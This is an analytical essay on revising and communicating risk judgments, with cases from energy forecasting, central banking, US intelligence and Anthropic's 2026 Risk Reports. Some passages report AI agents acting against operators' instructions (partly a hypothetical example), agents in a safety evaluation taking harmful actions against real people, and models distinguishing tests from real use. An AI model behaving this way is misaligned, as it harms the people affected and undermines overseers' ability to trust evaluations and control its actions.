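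But the reply doesn't explain the whole record, because the IEA also publishes real forecasts of renewable energy, and those needed large upward revisions too. *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021) reports that the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% within six months. A year and a half later, its forecast for renewables growth was 76% higher than the one it had made two years before, according to *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022). New policies accounted for part of that increase. Investors and ministers also use the agency's scenarios to plan, whatever it calls them. The IEA could have printed its past solar projections next to the new one so that readers could judge its record.

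The trouble was probably specific to how people modeled solar, since a general reluctance to revise doesn't fit the record either. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* uses data from Lopez and colleagues to show that the IEA cut its coal projections substantially between 2008 and 2010. Its projections of total energy demand were fairly accurate. Even Greenpeace, which supports solar power, underestimated it, as Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* points out. Lopez and colleagues suspect that the IEA's model left out ways to store solar power or turn it into fuels, which would limit how much solar the model could add.

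More recently the agency has revised its forecasts down as well as up. In October 2025 it cut its renewables forecast for 2025–30 by 5%, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025) puts the cut for the United States at almost 50%, after changes in federal policy. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes two scenarios from the 2025 outlook, so readers can now compare a cautious one, in which solar additions still stay flat at about 540 GW a year until 2035, with one in which solar keeps booming.

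### The Bank of England's next forecast starts from the last

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the staff start from the previous quarter's forecast and make small adjustments for new data. The staff and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then add their own judgments to those from earlier rounds. For instance, committee members came to believe that inflation was pushing up wages more persistently than the models implied, so they adjusted the wage and inflation forecasts by hand.

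Bernanke calls this "incrementalism" and doesn't condemn it outright, since a forecast that adjusts gradually is "sensible more often than not". The danger is that people keep correcting the output of a faulty model and never fix the model. If the same correction is necessary every quarter, that is evidence against the model.

The review doesn't show that incrementalism caused the Bank's large errors after the pandemic. Other central banks and private forecasters did about as badly, which suggests that shocks such as the jump in energy prices mattered more. To identify the causes of future errors, Bernanke proposes splitting each one into the parts due to outside shocks, the models and human judgment. Groupthink may be the problem if faults that nobody corrected explain most of the errors, but probably isn't if energy prices do.

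In 2012, an earlier reviewer, David Stockton, had made the same point about incremental changes. Staff also told Bernanke that the Bank used to hold "forecast challenge" meetings to air alternative views, but had apparently stopped. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 new recommendations. Because Stockton's point had to be made again, it would be worth checking in a few years whether the Bank has followed through.

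### Estimating before rereading

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to have authors make their own estimates before they see the previous ones. Someone outside the writing team collects the evidence in its original form, leaving out the previous edition and any summary that quotes it. Each author reads this evidence alone and writes down a figure with the two or three strongest reasons for it. They don't discuss their figures or open the previous edition until they have done this.

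Authors who wrote the last edition can't forget their own number. They can still write down a new estimate before rereading that edition, but blind estimates have to come from newcomers or outsiders, and the editor should ask whether those people have seen the old figure in the news. Language models that play the part of experts need the same precaution, because a model with web access can find the last edition in seconds.

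The anchoring experiments support blinding only indirectly, because their subjects made single estimates about questions they had not worked on before. Blinding also doesn't remove assumptions that everybody shares. An analyst in 2002 who had never read an earlier estimate on Iraq would still have presumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and Greenpeace underestimated solar power without starting from the IEA's files.

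### Rebuilding from nothing, and new authors

Heuer recommended that analysts periodically reexamine important questions from the ground up. The 2020 reassessment of climate sensitivity is a good example of the benefits, but it took 25 people four years. The Bank of England's staff were so busy with the current forecast that they had too little time to maintain the models behind it.

Rebuilding too often adds noise. Suppose a fresh panel's estimate is typically off by 4 percentage points, while the true risk typically changes by 2 points between editions. If every edition reports a new, independent panel's estimate, the errors of two successive panels combine to about 5.7 points (4 × √2). Nearly 90% of the variance in the reported changes would then be noise, and readers would look for events to explain it.

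A half-yearly report with forty judgments could rebuild ten of them in each edition. Every judgment would then get a full review every two years, while the other thirty in each edition would keep their continuity. Judgments with unexpectedly large errors should be rebuilt first.

The record gives little reason to expect the same effect from bringing in new authors, though that seems easier. The Bank's forecasts were incremental even though the forecast staff who answered Bernanke's survey had spent about three years in their roles on average, which he thought low. The IPCC recruits a new team for every report, though many authors return, and its sensitivity range stayed the same through several changes of team. New people who inherit the old file, model and template will mostly continue from where their predecessors stopped.

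A team also loses knowledge when authors leave. A newcomer may not know that the team considered an argument three editions ago and had a good reason to reject it, or that two sources are really one. It's better to keep some experienced authors and give newcomers a defined task, such as making the blind estimates, before they learn the team's existing view.

### Trigger points fixed in advance

Heuer also advised analysts to write down beforehand what would change their minds. The Iraq case shows why. UN inspectors returned a month after the estimate appeared. They found no sign of weapons work at the Amiriyah vaccine institute, one of the sites that analysts suspected of producing biological agents, and analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience.

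If the analysts had asked themselves in October how much a clean inspection would lower their estimate, they would have had to name a figure or admit that no inspection could count against it. They could defend answering "not at all" only if a positive finding would not have raised the estimate either.

The writers of the invented report set a trigger point when they promised to raise their estimate after a first government finding. Without it, they might have left the estimate unchanged because a US$2 million loss is far below US$100 million.

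Triggers work only for events that somebody foresaw, and they can stop working. For example, a trigger tied to the tests that no longer register Anthropic's progress might never go off. A trigger for one large event also won't go off when small pieces of news accumulate. To catch that accumulation, writers can multiply the likelihood ratios of everything since the last full review, except the passage of time, and reopen the judgment once the product rises above 2 or falls below 0.5. With ten items at 1.1 each, the product would pass 2 at the eighth.

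Triggers add some rigidity. One can go off for a poor reason, such as a regulator's ruling that a court overturns a week later. So when a trigger goes off, the writers should have to reopen the judgment and explain what they decided, but they should be able to argue against the default change in confidence.

### A challenger with time and access

Asking people to argue against an anchor reduces the anchor's effect in the laboratory. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported an experiment in which they suggested a high or a low price for a used car to car experts, then asked them to value it. The gap between the two groups' estimates was about two-thirds smaller when the experts first listed reasons why the suggested price might be wrong.

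Assigning one person to play devil's advocate for a whole team is less reliable. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who faced a role-playing devil's advocate thought up more arguments for their original position, while sincere dissent led to more original thinking. The best challenger is therefore someone who actually disagrees. Such people are easy to find on AI risk, so the team could choose a skeptic to challenge an alarming judgment and a worried expert to challenge a reassuring one.

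US intelligence agencies had red teams and devil's advocates available in 2002, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that anyone had used them to question whether Iraq had active weapons programs. Nobody saw the need for a challenge. A team that is sure of its judgment won't request one, so the editor has to schedule it.

The CIA brought in contractors to study the aluminum tubes that it believed Iraq wanted for enriching uranium. The contractors received information only from the CIA, didn't question other agencies about their analysis and finished in one day. The committee counted this as collective rationalization. A useful challenger needs the original evidence, access to people who disagree, at least several days and the right to publish a reply. That costs money and delays the edition, so in most reports it makes sense only for the few judgments that readers depend on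 most.

### The invented report's blind estimate

In this invented example, the report's writers rebuild their main judgment in January 2028, halfway to the deadline. Three returning writers start from July's estimate of 20%. They lower it to about 14% because six more months have passed without the event, then raise it to 15% to account for a little new evidence. Five outsiders who haven't seen any earlier edition read the original documents and give estimates of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 60%, with a median of 30%.

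An editor who belongs to neither group first checks that everyone answered the same question. The outsider who said 60% had taken US$100 million to mean a year's total losses instead of the loss from a single incident. The corrected answer is 35%, which leaves the median unchanged.

Next, the editor asks both groups to write out their reasoning as a starting probability and a series of likelihood ratios. The last column gives the values they agree on.

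| Evidence | Returning writers | Blind outsiders | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance for 12 months, before any ruling | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ruling on the US$2 million loss, April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three findings on smaller losses, August to December 2027 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| A major insurer excludes losses caused by disobedient agents | 1 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Resulting estimate | 15% | 30% | 24% |

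Most of the gap comes from the three small findings. The returning writers had dismissed each one as it arrived because it was far below the threshold, which is the habit Heuer described. But the US$2 million loss was also far below the threshold, and they had tripled the odds because of it. The three findings came from different countries and concerned agents from different developers, so they weren't reports of the same event. The returning writers accept the outsiders' ratio of 2.

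The discussion of the insurer goes the other way. The outsiders had seen only a news report and took the exclusion for new evidence. One of the returning writers remembers that the insurer's notice to its customers cited the US$2 million loss, which both groups had already counted, so they agree to a ratio of 1.

The new estimate is 24%, which the report gives as "about 25%". Averaging 15% and 30% would have given 22.5%, which is close only by luck. If the returning writers had been wrong about both items, averaging would have kept half of their error.

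If the two groups still disagree after going through the list, the editor should print both figures and the piece of evidence that divides them. The editor should not let the returning writers decide the figure merely because theirs is already in print. The writers keep both original estimates on file. Once the outcomes of a few dozen judgments are known, they can check whether the blind or the informed figures were usually closer, and weight them accordingly.

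## Telling readers what changed and why

The invented report put its main judgment at about 10% in January 2027, 20% in July and 25% the following January. The writers have a dated list of the evidence behind each change, but readers have seen only the three numbers. Readers also need a change statement, the part of an edition where the writers explain which judgments changed, by how much and why.

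US intelligence analysts have to write something similar. Under the seventh tradecraft standard in ODNI's Directive 203, they must state whether each major judgment is consistent with earlier published analysis, departs from it, or covers a topic for the first time. They should also make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgment. The explanation can be short but shouldn't be boilerplate.

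If analysts cite new information when they revise a judgment, readers can ask who supplied it. If only the reasoning has changed, readers can check it and ask whether it affects other judgments too. The CIA's 2025 shift on the origin of COVID-19 came from different reasoning, since officials said the agency had reexamined intelligence it already held.

ODNI's standard doesn't mention judgments that analysts drop. Few readers would notice if a report went from forty judgments to thirty-nine, and the missing judgment may be one that was turning out to be wrong. A series should therefore label each judgment as new, changed, unchanged or dropped.

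### When nothing has changed

ODNI makes an exception for recurrent products such as daily crisis reports. Their writers must note any changes, but if there are none, they "need not confirm consistency with previous editions". This makes sense for a daily report because its readers saw yesterday's edition, and confirming every unchanged judgment each morning would make it harder to notice one that had changed.

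Commenting only on changed judgments makes less sense for a report on AI that comes out twice a year. Suppose its writers review 32 of their forty judgments, run out of time for the other eight, and change eight of the 32. Readers then see no comment on 32 judgments, a quarter of which weren't reviewed. In a daily report somebody might fix that within days, but here it lasts at least six months. Between its February and August reports in 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to the far more capable Mythos models.

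If the writers don't comment on a rating, readers can also miss a real change that was too small to alter it. The invented report's second judgment puts the risk of an incident with more than 10,000 deaths at roughly 1 in 10,000. If the writers decided that the regulator's ruling had tripled that risk to 3 in 10,000, the printed rating would stay the same, because it is rounded to the nearest power of ten.

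The best argument for the exemption is that compulsory confirmations turn into the boilerplate ODNI warns against. Writers who must confirm forty judgments will soon paste "remains unchanged" forty times. A table with one row per judgment is harder to fill in by habit if each row requires the date of the last review and the newest evidence the writers considered. For the five or six main judgments, they can add a sentence about the strongest evidence for changing the rating.

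### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In December 2007 the US government published the key judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program. The last page was a table comparing them with the judgments of May 2005. In 2005 the analysts had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it hadn't restarted it by mid-2007. They also said they didn't know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons.

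Anyone could see from the table within a minute that the agencies had reversed a major judgment. But the table had no column for reasons, and the published pages didn't describe the intelligence that had changed the analysts' minds, presumably to protect its sources. Critics offered their own explanations. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, accused the agencies of making policy.

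Iran halted its weapons work in 2003, before both estimates. The two columns also made it look as if the halt came between 2005 and 2007. In fact, the analysts had learned something new about 2003, which made their 2005 judgment look doubtful. A careful reader could work this out from the dates, but the table would have been clearer with a sentence on whether the agencies thought that judgment had been wrong.

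The definition of "nuclear weapons program" caused the most trouble. A footnote limited it to weapons design and secret work on uranium. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was continuing and could eventually supply material for a bomb. Many people who read only that Iran had "halted" its program thought the danger had mostly passed. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a victory. George W. Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would present the estimate differently if he could do it again, because weapons design was probably the least significant part of the program.

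The main finding has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities took place after that. But many readers misunderstood what had changed, even though the analysts had printed the old judgments next to the new ones. Adding a column to the table for the cause of each change, and a line at the top saying that enrichment had not stopped, could have prevented some of this confusion.

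### Six reasons a rating can change

A rating can change for at least six reasons, and they have different implications for someone who has to decide what to do.

| Cause | Example | Was the last rating wrong? | Has the danger itself changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | A criminal group starts using a new AI agent | No | Yes |
| New evidence about old facts | Analysts learn in 2007 what Iran did in 2003 | Yes in hindsight, but it may have been reasonable | Not because of the evidence |
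| Elapsed time | Three quiet months pass before a fixed deadline | No | No, there is only less time left |
| Method | A test replaces a staff survey | Perhaps | Nobody can tell until the writers use both methods once |
| Definition | A loss threshold rises from US$100 million to US$1 billion | No | Nobody can tell until the writers also rate the old wording |
| Corrected error | Writers counted a safeguard that was switched off | Yes | No, it was higher all along |

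When a report on AI agents raises its risk rating from "very low" to "low", an insurer's response should depend on the reason. If a recent event raised the risk, the insurer should charge more from now on. If the writers found new evidence about old facts or corrected an error, the insurer has been charging too little for some time and should review the policies it has already sold. If they only changed a definition, the insurer may not need to do anything.

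New evidence and corrected errors are easy to confuse, and writers have a motive to blur the difference because "we have learned more" sounds better than "we made a mistake". A fair test is whether the writers could reasonably have found the information when they gave the rating. A company that misjudges its own safeguards usually could have checked them, unlike American analysts in 2005, who could not look inside Iran's weapons offices.

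A change can also have several causes, and the writers should then give the size of each. This is hard because each cause's share in percentage points depends on the order in which the causes are applied, although the total does not. In April 2027, three quiet months and a ruling against an agent moved the invented report's main judgment from 10% to 22%. If the quiet months come first, they lower the estimate by about 1 point, and the ruling then raises it by about 14. If the ruling comes first, it raises the estimate by 15 points, to 25%, and the quiet months then lower it by about 2.5. The likelihood ratios, 0.87 for the quiet months and 3 for the ruling, are the same in either order, so writers who want to break a change into parts should print the ratios or keep to one order.

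### The invented report's change statement

April falls between two editions, but a reader who waited until July would spend three months with a figure that the writers no longer believe. They publish a short note:

> In January we judged it very unlikely (about 10%) that by 31 December 2028 a national government will attribute losses above US$100 million to an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions. We now judge it unlikely (about 22%). We raised the estimate because a regulator ruled this month that an agent had cost a company US$2 million by acting against instructions. In January we said that a first finding of this kind would raise our estimate by at least 5 points. We think the ruling is about three times as probable if a finding above US$100 million is coming as it is otherwise. Three months without a finding above US$100 million lowered the estimate slightly. The event,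 the deadline and our method are the same, and we don't consider January's figure a mistake. Our confidence is still low because that factor of three is our own guess.

The writers normally round to the nearest 5 points, but here they print 22% so that anyone who repeats the calculation gets the published figure. They also mention the promise they made in January, because otherwise readers could suspect them of picking a reason after the fact.

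The first two sentences of the last paragraph briefly rule out three of the six causes: method, definition and corrected error. The ruling doesn't quite prove that agents are becoming more dangerous, though the fourth paragraph of a news story might still say it does. Suppose the US$2 million loss happened in October 2026. The ruling is then an event when judging what governments will find, but new evidence about an old fact when judging how dangerous agents were in 2026. A chart that showed the danger rising in April 2027 would be misleading.

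The July estimate is 20%, double the figure in the January edition but slightly below the one in the April note. Readers may have seen only one of the earlier figures, so the July statement should print 10%, 22% and 20% with their dates. It should also keep the word "unlikely". On ODNI's scale, 20% is the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and returning to "very unlikely" would suggest that the April ruling no longer counted.

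### "Key developments" in the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists key changes in the world since the first edition, published in January 2025. AI agents could now complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

Other items concern what people know. Bengio's team reports more evidence that attackers are using AI in real cyberattacks. The item doesn't make clear whether the attacks have become more common or security teams have become better at spotting AI's role. The team also reports a change in corporate policy that came from uncertainty about the models. Several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

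The list leaves out the authors' own earlier judgments. For example, both editions concluded that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. By the second edition, models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result was weaker evidence than before. A reader would want to know whether this made the authors less sure of their conclusion. An entry such as "unchanged, but with less confidence, because tests have become less reliable" would have answered the question.

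One reason for the omission is that the report reviews other people's research and more than 100 experts contributed to it, so its authors may not have a single prior judgment to revise. Another is that the existing list gives policymakers the news quickly. But policymakers could get much of that news elsewhere, while only the authors can explain how it changed their assessment. The authors could start by printing one judgment for each main risk next to the corresponding judgment from the previous report.

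### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are easier to compare because each one rates each main risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires the reports to describe, for every risk, the company's evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and the danger that remains despite them. The reports must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

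Each report covers the situation on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Its April rating for Mythos Preview was one such update. The document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.8 discusses how the new model "affects or changes" the analysis in the latest Risk Report. ODNI asks its analysts for something very similar.

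The policy also requires Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report any safeguards that departed from its description in the previous report, and how that affected the level of risk. Anthropic must also review decisions to use new models internally between reports, and safety goals it failed to meet. But none of these requirements covers naming the ratings that changed or explaining the changes.

Anthropic documents changes to the policy better than changes to its risk ratings. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log that summarizes each new version of the policy and, for some versions, includes a copy with the edits marked. A reader can quickly learn from the log that the company reworded its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026, but has to compare two long documents, the second of them 186 pages, to learn how its rating of that risk changed between February and August.

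### The ratings of February and August

The February ratings below come from the summary table in Anthropic's report. The August ratings are those reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the security blogger rud.is, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
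| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, corrected in August to low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The rating in the first row changed for several reasons. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The main one, according to rud.is, was an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July, in which AI agents with internet access took potentially harmful actions against real people and organizations. That event came after 15 July, the last date the report covers. The policy lets Anthropic include later information without promising that it is complete. The "low" rating therefore reflects some information from after 15 July, but it is not a full assessment of the risk on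 14 August, when the report came out.

Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had chosen "low" out of caution because of greater uncertainty. If the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt those arguments, "low" is the better estimate, even though the explanation makes it sound like a rating the company doesn't believe.

Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that the total risk in the August report would have been at least "low" even without the incidents. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that the report divides this total into three parts: natural misalignment that causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, natural misalignment that causes harm in some other way, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. Anthropic argues that the risk from the first is "very low" and the risk from each of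 the others is "low", and the total can't be lower than any of its parts. Some of the increase since February may therefore come from the new way of adding up the risk.

The definition changed too. In February, Anthropic's definition included a model that distorted safety research "inadvertently", and listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. In August it left out honest mistakes and sloppy code. That change alone should have lowered the rating, but the February definition referred to "catastrophic" outcomes and the August one to "significantly harmful" ones, which may be broader. Anthropic could have explained the net effect in one sentence. Without that explanation, nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk rose under the February definition.

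It is disputed whether the risk rating for automated research rose in August. The blogger at rud.is writes that it "stays at" low. Anthropic's February table had "very low", which would make August an increase. But in the February chapter on automated research, Anthropic wrote that it had enough evidence to consider the risk "low for the time being", and in its summary it called the risks in all four categories "low". The blogger may have compared August with those sentences. Both readings are reasonable because Anthropic used two ratings in one document.

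The evidence behind this rating had also changed. In February Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By August it also had a test of how often a model can find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The next edition can report the new score alongside the rating. If the score reaches 75% while the rating is still "low", readers can ask why.

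In the last row, the wording of the rating stayed the same, but the question it answers changed. In February, the category covered moderately resourced groups that use AI to create or obtain new weapons. In May, Anthropic reworded the matching threshold in its policy to focus on whether AI can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes others. Even if the risk is still "low" under the narrower question, it could be higher under the old one. A change table could accurately mark this row "unchanged", but it would need a note explaining that the question had changed.

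Anthropic supported this rating with numbers. It treated a 1 in 50 chance of such a catastrophe per decade as the high end of the estimates, and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 400, and Mowshowitz thinks the high end is too low. But if a future edition revises the 1 in 50 figure, readers will see by how much.

### The corrected rating

Anthropic's most unusual change was correcting its published February rating after discovering that contractors' conversations had run without its bioweapon filters. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and, according to rud.is, covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

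This is a retrospective correction, since the rating was wrong when Anthropic gave it. Calling the information "new evidence" would have been too generous, because the company already had it. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the correction doesn't depend on whether anyone came to harm. A risk can be higher than the writers thought without anything bad happening, just as a driver with broken brakes may get home safely.

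Anthropic closed the gap in April, three months before the August report's coverage date. The rating did not return to "very low", because the company had become less confident that no similar gap existed. It was right to be less confident. Suppose Anthropic had thought there was a 10% chance that its checks were poor enough to miss failures for months. If an eleven-month gap is ten times as likely with poor checks as with good ones, finding one raises that chance to about 53%. Fixing the known gap does little to lower it, though an audit of the other safeguards could.

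If one safeguard can fail unnoticed for eleven months, Anthropic has some reason to be less sure of its other safeguards and the ratings that depend on them. Its case against dangerous misalignment, for example, also relies on monitoring that it believes is working. After an error, a change statement should say which other judgments the writers reconsidered. Anthropic should also correct every earlier document that relied on the filters during those eleven months, not only the latest Risk Report.

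The correction was hard to find because it was in the report's fourth section, and most news coverage led with the misalignment rating, as The Next Web pointed out. Writers can make readers less likely to miss a correction by putting it on the first page, separate from changes in current risk. Here two lines would have been enough, one giving Anthropic's revised view of the risk in February and one giving its view of the risk in August.

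### METR's two reviews

METR published two versions of its review of the February chapter on automated research. The original assesses the chapter as Anthropic first published it. The updated version takes account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR's original and updated reviews differ mainly over one survey answer. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but one participant had never directly answered the question. METR thought it more accurate to write that 15 participants, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. In the original review, METR counted this as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. It dropped the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the sentence.

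METR recommends that readers use the original, which is a good choice because if only the updated version existed, nobody could tell that a mistake had been corrected. Anyone who edits a report after publication should likewise keep the first text available and mark the changes. Otherwise, two people could cite different sentences from what they think is the same document.

In both reviews, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence from its own tests and the model's months of public use.

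The rating stayed the same, but the evidence for it had changed. Printing only "unchanged" would hide this and give Anthropic more credit than it deserves, since evidence that arrived in March or April can't show that the company had good reasons in February. The change statement could be "The rating is unchanged at very low. Our survey was weaker support than we suggested, and we now rely on outside tests and the record of public use." Anyone scoring the series later would also want to know that the rating held up better than the original argument for it.

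METR's other criticisms concern the step from evidence to conclusion, so a bigger survey would not answer them. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that this doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration, since AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction. METR also thought that AI research was probably an early warning for automation in other fields, but wanted an argument for treating it as one.

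The process was slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic both final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had already assessed Mythos Preview, but METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. A reader in May could easily have mistaken that agreement for reassurance about Anthropic's newest model.

### A company that rates itself

Anthropic assesses how dangerous its own products are, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. A higher risk rating could slow sales or invite regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, calls the reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

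The record from February to August gives some reason for trust. Anthropic raised a rating, corrected an old one against its own interest and disclosed several embarrassing failures. A company set on looking safe would have been less likely to publish all this. Mowshowitz, who was skeptical of the reports at first, was moderately reassured, on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Outsiders can't check that assumption, because they see only the errors the company chose to publish.

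Self-interest may affect the explanations more than the ratings. When a rating goes up, a company would rather attribute it to "an abundance of caution" than to an event or a mistake, because caution suggests that nothing is wrong. When a rating goes down, the company would rather credit safer models than a narrower definition. Readers have the most reason to be careful when the only cause given for a change is flattering to the company.

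Outside review helps, but the policy requires it only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that cross the threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the policy excludes organizations whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

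Even an independent reviewer needs Anthropic's cooperation to see anything that isn't public. For the February review, METR agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and redacted nothing. METR disclosed the arrangement and said it wanted to limit such control to redactions in future. But a reviewer who knows that a harsh report might be blocked has a reason to soften it, and readers can't tell from the published text whether that happened.

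Under the policy, reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They aren't asked to check the changes since the last report, though this would add little work. A reviewer with access to both unredacted editions could fill in a table with the old rating, the new rating and the cause of each difference before seeing Anthropic's version, and then publish both versions. For automated research, the reviewer would first have had to ask whether February's rating was "low" or "very low".

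## Scoring past editions

A change statement explains why a judgment changed, but it doesn't show whether the writers tend to be right, and few organizations can show that. Between 1955 and 1962, US intelligence agencies wrote nearly 150 "validity studies" of the estimates that Sherman Kent's office had overseen. Most called the estimate "generally accurate" or something similar, without counting how many of its judgments had come true. Kent later admitted he was relieved when the program gradually ended.

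### The Brier score and its three parts

Writers who state probabilities can score their past judgments instead of just calling them "generally accurate". The Brier score for one judgment is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A report's score is the average over its judgments. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

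Suppose the deadlines have passed for 20 judgments. The writers gave ten of them an 80% chance, and nine came true. They gave the other ten a 20% chance, and one came true. Eighteen forecasts were off by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04 each, and two were off by 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64 each. The average squared error is 0.10.

That figure mixes the writers' skill with the difficulty of their questions, so analysts usually split it:

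Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

| Part | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | Share of events that happened × share that didn't | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Discrimination | Average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate | (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 |
| Calibration error | Average squared gap between the stated probability and each group's rate | (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |

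So 0.10 = 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.01. The writers sorted the events well but look underconfident, because their 80% events happened 90% of the time and their 20% events happened 10% of the time.

The split matters even more for rare harms. If five of a hundred possible disasters happen, a writer who gave each a 5% probability scores 0.0475, less than half the score in the example, despite showing no discrimination between the disasters that happened and those that didn't. A risk report that cites a low Brier score should give the outcome variance beside it.

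### Why one edition is too few

The writers in the example may only have been lucky. If each of the ten events really had an 80% chance, nine or more would happen 38% of the time:

10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ = 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38

Pooling editions helps. The table counts a 20% event that didn't happen as a success, and assumes that the stated probabilities are exactly right.

| Judgments scored | Successes | Chance of at least that many |
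|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 21% |
| 40 | 36 | 8% |
| 80 | 72 | 1% |

A team with 20 scored judgments per edition would therefore need about four editions before it could be fairly sure of its underconfidence.

Even that is optimistic for AI, where one surprise can settle many judgments at once. If the outcomes of 80 judgments have an average correlation of 0.2, they give about as much information about the overall success rate as five independent ones (80/(1 + 79 × 0.2)). Adding more judgments about the same six months hardly helps, so the writers need editions from periods when AI developed in different ways.

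Repeated estimates of one event don't add outcomes either. Suppose 2028 ends without the US$100 million finding. The invented report's writers had put the chance at 10% for three months, 22% for three, 20% for six and 25% for six. If they then put it at 15% for the last six months, their average score over the 24 months would be 0.039. A rival who had stayed at 10% throughout would have a better score, 0.01. The rival's better score doesn't show that the writers were wrong to raise their estimate after the regulator's ruling, because events with a 22% chance usually don't happen. The writers should count the whole series of estimates as one entry in their record, with its average score.

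### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

The most detailed public record of an intelligence unit's accuracy comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts put a number from 0 to 10 next to each forecast in internal versions of their reports but left the numbers out of the finished versions. Mandel writes in *Policy Options* that the numbers also reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. A team that doesn't want to publish percentages could keep the same kind of private record.

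Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance in outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The forecasts therefore accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes.

The analysts did well even on harder questions. Some of the forecasts look easy, such as one that gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, since most countries don't start a war in that time. But Mandel and Barnes also had experts sort the forecasts by difficulty. In pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had given the first a higher probability 97% of the time among easier forecasts and 91% among harder ones. Senior analysts did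 slightly better than junior ones.

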